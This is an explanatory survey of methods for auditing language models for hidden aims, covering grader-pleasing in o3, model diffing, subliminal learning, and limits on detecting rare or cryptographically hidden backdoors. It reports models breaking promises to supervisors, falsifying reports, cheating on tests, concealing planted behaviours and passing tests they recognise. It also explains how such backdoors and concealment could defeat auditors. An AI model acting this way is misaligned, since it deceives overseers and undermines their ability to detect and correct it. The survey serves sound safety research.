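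Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
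|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The result was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the gaps changed comparatively little. If the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

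To check that the method could identify other aims, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

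The comparison between stages is more convincing than either measurement alone. If the documents about the grader were more believable than the others, every stage would seem more reward-seeking than it is, but that couldn't explain the increase from early to late. Still, all the stages come from one run of one model, and a fine-tuned copy may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents.

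The method also doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model may value reward for its own sake, or it may want to avoid modification so it can pursue another goal later. Either motive would produce the same gap as long as a grader is present.

### Comparing a model with its base version

Højmark and colleagues had to decide in advance which goals to test, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. If the auditor has the base model (the version before fine-tuning), comparing the two models can suggest where to start.

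*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and, at each of the first five token positions, averages the difference between their activations across the texts. Suppose the differences at one position on four texts are (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0). Averaging cancels the differences that vary from text to text and keeps the change common to all of them. The method then translates this average into words and adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change.

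The paper tested the method on 33 models fine-tuned to have an unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For the financial model, the average translated into words like "stocks" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. When it had these results, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as when it could only question the two versions, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

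However, these models were unrealistically easy test cases. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training data about a single subject. Mixing unrelated text into that data mostly removed the traces.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used only the scores that the two versions give to possible next fragments of text. At each position in ordinary web text, they listed the fragments whose scores had risen most, then counted how often each fragment appeared on the lists. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.01% to 0.1% in a text about taxes. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, and the change adds only about 0.0014 nats to the KL divergence. But the score has risen by about 2.3, enough to stand out if it happens across many texts.

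This worked better than comparing activations at every mixture of training data tested, including mixtures with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. For comparison, Kocher and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors trying to identify deliberately underperforming models classified only one model in five correctly.

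Asking a model about its hidden behaviour is a poor substitute for such comparisons. *AuditBench* (2026) planted behaviours in models and trained the models not to reveal them when asked, which made them do so far less often. But comparing written answers can fail too. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of comparing answers on a model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Both methods detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither identified the assumption.

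Even a successful comparison mostly identifies the subject of the fine-tuning rather than a goal. A model with false beliefs about baking produces "cake" in the analysis even if it isn't pursuing any goal, so the auditor still has to test how the model behaves. The comparison also misses any goal that both versions share, just as a shared goal wouldn't appear among a crosscoder's exclusive features.

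The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone intended the change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found signs of censorship, specific to one model's later training, on topics sensitive in China. According to the paper, the evidence doesn't establish whether someone installed this deliberately or it was a side effect. The signal was much weaker than for models with planted backdoors. A developer who wants to hide a change may try to defeat the comparison, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests detection methods on backdoors designed to evade them.

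### A preference for cats, learned from numbers

One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up only of numbers. It came from work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning. They had a teacher model with some trait generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences. The student acquired the trait even though the numbers were unrelated to it. This generally happened only if the teacher and student started from the same base model.

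A network with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its preference for cats is u and its output is u + v. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to prefer cats changes its weights to (1, 0), so its output is now 1. If we train the student to output 1 as well, gradient descent raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). The student's preference for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5 without any training on cats.

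A student that starts with weights (1, 2) outputs 3. Training it to output 1 lowers both weights by 1, so the first weight, its liking for cats, falls from 1 to 0. The same training data can therefore have opposite effects on students with different starting weights.

Someone who read only the number sequences would have no reason to suspect a preference for cats, but comparing the student with its base version revealed it easily. The average difference in their activations translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and GPT-5's description of the fine-tuning got the highest grade.

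A model's ancestry can therefore be evidence about its goals even when its training data looks harmless. If auditors find a hidden aim in one model, they have reason to examine others that started from the same base and trained on its outputs. Behavioural maps recover ancestry well, so they can help find these relatives. But someone has to discover the aim in at least one model first, and auditors still need to test each relative, because a shared origin lets a trait pass between models without guaranteeing that it did.

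## What can no finite set of comparisons reveal?

An auditor who traces a hidden aim through a family of models has a limited number of reference networks and probes, limited numerical precision and limited computing time. Each of these constraints restricts what comparisons can reveal, whichever score the auditor uses. The restrictions rest on different assumptions, and some matter much less in practice than in theory.

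### More networks than descriptions

Suppose we describe a network by its similarity to twenty reference networks, with each score between 0 and 1 and given to two decimal places. Each score can take 101 values, so there are 101²⁰ (about 10⁴⁰) possible descriptions. But networks can compute infinitely many functions, because even a single unit that multiplies its input by w computes a different function for every w. So at least one description must fit infinitely many functions.

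Real computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, but this hardly helps. A design with a billion 16-bit weights has about 10 to the power of 4.8 billion possible settings. Some of these differ only in the order of the units, but a layer of 10,000 units has only about 10 to the power of 36,000 orderings, so treating reordered networks as the same barely reduces the total. We would need about 2.4 billion scores to have as many possible descriptions as settings.

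In 1956, Edward Moore proved a related result about finite-state machines, which are devices that move between a limited number of internal states as they receive inputs. As Fields explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012), for any such machine and any finite set of experiments, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. The machine may have states it hasn't entered yet, so experiments can establish a minimum number of states but never a maximum.

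The counting argument shows that some networks share a description, but these may not include any two networks we care about. Telling apart the 1,018 language models in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* requires only 1,018 different descriptions, and two scores between 0 and 1, each given to two decimals, allow 10,201. Just 42 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among these models. A short description may therefore be enough for a stated purpose, such as identifying a model's family.

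However, some of this regularity probably comes from how the researchers chose the models. They took 1,000 of the most downloaded small models from a single leaderboard and added 18 from DeepSeek. A model built to deceive its testers might not follow the same pattern.

Limiting how complicated the unknown network can be also weakens the argument. Gargantini, in *Conformance Testing*, notes that for every test of whether a machine follows its specification, one can build a faulty machine that passes. But if we know the maximum number of states, a finite test can catch every fault. In the easiest case, the tester can put the machine into any state and make it output its current state. The test then takes four steps for each combination of input and state, or 24 steps for a machine with two inputs and three states. Researchers can do something similar by setting and reading a network's activations,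 but a layer of 1,000 units with 16-bit activations has about 10 to the power of 4,800 states.

Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* proves a bound based on the number of parameters rather than the number of states. It applies to a family in which r parameters, or adjustable numbers, determine each member. Experimental results must depend analytically on these parameters, which means roughly that a power series describes the dependence around every point. If the measurements are exact, 2r + 1 randomly chosen experiments distinguish every pair of members that any experiment in the same class could distinguish.

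A reference network can serve as an experiment here. For networks with tanh units, the squared distance between two networks' outputs on a fixed probe set depends analytically on both sets of weights. About two billion random references would therefore be enough for networks with a billion weights. If the networks used in practice belonged to an analytic family with only 42 parameters, 85 random references would be enough.

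This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because an exact measurement has infinitely many digits. The theorem fails if the dependence is merely smooth, and it doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose units have a kink at zero.

### Behaviour that almost never appears

Suppose a network behaves exactly like a harmless reference except on one input in a million. On a probe set that contains none of these inputs, the behavioural distance between the two is zero, and both are equally far from every other network. If each random probe triggers the behaviour with probability ε, the probability that at least one of m probes does so is

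1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If each independent probe has a one-in-a-million chance (ε) of triggering a behaviour, 100,000 probes have about a 9.5% chance of revealing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that keeping the probability of missing the behaviour to at most η takes about ln(1/η)/ε probes. A 95% chance of seeing it (η = 0.05) therefore takes about three million. Adding reference networks doesn't reduce this number, because they all answer the same probes.

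A behaviour that is rare in tests may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose one model has a fault that appears in one test in a million but in half of ordinary use, and another model never fails. Srivastava's bound implies that after 100,000 tests, any method of estimating the failure rate is wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

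Chosen probes do much better than random ones if we know which subjects to test. If one in a hundred texts on a suspicious subject triggers the behaviour, 300 probes on that subject give a 95% chance of finding it. Comparing a model with its base version can suggest such subjects. The order of the probes can also matter. One faulty machine in Gargantini's chapter produces the right outputs for the inputs a, b, a, b, a, b, but the inputs b, a, b, a, b, a expose the fault.

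This advantage depends on the triggers having some pattern. Srivastava proves that if they are scattered among the inputs without any pattern, the chance of finding one is at most mε, or 10% in the example, even if the tester chooses each probe based on all earlier answers.

Researchers can sometimes forecast a rare behaviour before seeing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even when it was far too low for one to appear. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous queries.

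Their formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent in the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The forecast is then 10 to the power of −4.5 for 10,000 queries and 10 to the power of −3.4, or about 1 in 2,400, for 100,000.

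When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in actual use, and that the highest probabilities grow steadily with the number of queries. A model that recognizes tests could break the first assumption, and a behaviour with a sharp trigger may leave no trend to extrapolate. The method also measures the model's own probabilities rather than comparing it with other models.

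### Changes that no efficient test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain deliberately altered models from unaltered ones, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). ("Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

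The theorem covers comparisons because a comparison is a kind of test. It applies to any classifier if testers can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Even with the original model as a reference, these testers can't feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ. For testers who can read all the weights, the proof covers only certain simple training methods, not those used for today's language models.

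The theorem concerns people who alter a model on purpose. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether something similar could happen without deliberate tampering. It considers a model that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. But trained networks are already very hard to understand, so a less precise form of concealment is more plausible. Developers can observe the whole training process, which may make detection feasible again.

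Another possibility is to check each input as it arrives instead of certifying the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. An attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes a model's answer to it, while changing at most a fraction ε of all answers. A defender then receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. If computing time is unlimited, the defender can use a kind of comparison:

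1. Collect the suspect model's answers to m random inputs, and train a new model on them.
2. Repeat this several times with fresh inputs.
3. Flag the given input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it.

The number m must be large enough for the new models to learn the normal behaviour, but small enough that their training data rarely includes an altered answer. Let d be the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights. With the best learning method, a new model's error rate is at most about d/m, and the chance that its training data includes an altered answer is at most mε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a hundred million, choosing m = 300,000 keeps both at about 0.3%. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing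 time can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

They also proved that, with realistic limits on computing time, even checking a single input is infeasible in the worst case. ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work against a model with a hidden aim of its own. The trigger would no longer be random, and models trained from scratch could develop the same aim. Those models would then agree with the suspect model, so the defender would see nothing wrong.

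### A flaw that every network shares

Suppose three networks judge whether mushrooms are edible, and they agree on every question. They may all be right, or they may all accept a poisonous species that appears in 10% of the questions. The table shows how often each network's answers differ from the others' and from the truth.

| Network | From A | From B | From C | From the truth, if all are sound | From the truth, if all share the flaw |
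|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The distances between the networks are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in. A thousand more references with the same flaw would only add more zeros. The same is true of an aim that every network has, if we compare the networks by how strongly they pursue it.

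A single reference that somebody understands independently resolves the ambiguity. If an expert examines C and finds the flaw, then A and B must have it too, because their answers are identical to C's. Testing A directly on the poisonous species would work just as well.

Most groups of networks share their traits only partly, but adding more references of one kind still provides little new information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents that run the same language model make the same mistakes on a set of 50 questions. Across four model families, the average correlation between two such agents' errors was 0.68. If n forecasters' errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the group is worth about

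n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4, and even a million would be worth less than 1.5.

References from different companies are better, but their errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. A new reference from another large developer would probably share all three with the existing ones.

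It can also be hard to tell whether models agree more than expected. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. But suppose 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model guesses independently on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 80% of the questions, even though neither has influenced the other.

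*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on a baseline like this one. The baseline usually comes from the models being compared, because we judge a question hard when many models get it wrong. A flaw that all the models share can therefore make a question look hard.

### Which losses more data would repair

Under strong assumptions, agreement alone can reveal how accurate each network is. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger proved this in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) for three or more classifiers that make independent errors. In the simplest case, the correct answer is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and each classifier is equally accurate on both. If classifier A has accuracy π_A, let v_A = 2π_A − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Classifiers A and B then agree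 with probability (1 + v_A v_B)/2.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products are then v_A v_B = 0.48, v_A v_C = 0.32 and v_B v_C = 0.24, so

v_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

If v_A is 0.8, the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Nobody needed to know a single correct answer to calculate them.

With n questions, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But v_A could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%, and the agreement rates would be exactly the same however many questions we asked. To rule this out, Jaffe and colleagues have to assume that most of the classifiers are better than random. A few questions with known answers would also show which set of accuracies is right.

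The mushroom networks violate the assumption of independent errors. They agree on everything, so the same calculation would give each an accuracy of 100%, even if they all accept the poisonous species.

We can test whether more data would repair a loss by asking whether two different networks would still have the same description given unlimited data of the same kind. Sampling error would disappear, though reducing it can take many prompts. Wu and colleagues bound the error in estimating the average squared distance between two models' answers to random prompts. If this distance never exceeds 1 for any prompt, about 74,000 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, or roughly two decimal places. Three decimal places would take about 7.4 million. More data would also repair losses from using too few anchors or sampling too few inputs to catch a rare trigger.

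Other differences between networks stay hidden because of the relation used to compare them. Linear CKA never distinguishes a representation from its rotated copy, and the KL divergence between two networks' outputs can approach zero while their representations remain quite different. An overly flexible map between networks will match almost anything, and a model that can detect when it is being tested can pass every test it detects. More data of the same kind doesn't help in any of these cases, so researchers need a different relation or a direct measurement.

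When a network and all its references share a flaw, the relation used to compare them may be adequate, and the problem may be the choice of references. Adding references with the same flaw will never expose it, but adding one without the flaw will produce a distance above zero. That distance shows only that the two networks differ, so someone still has to find out which is right.
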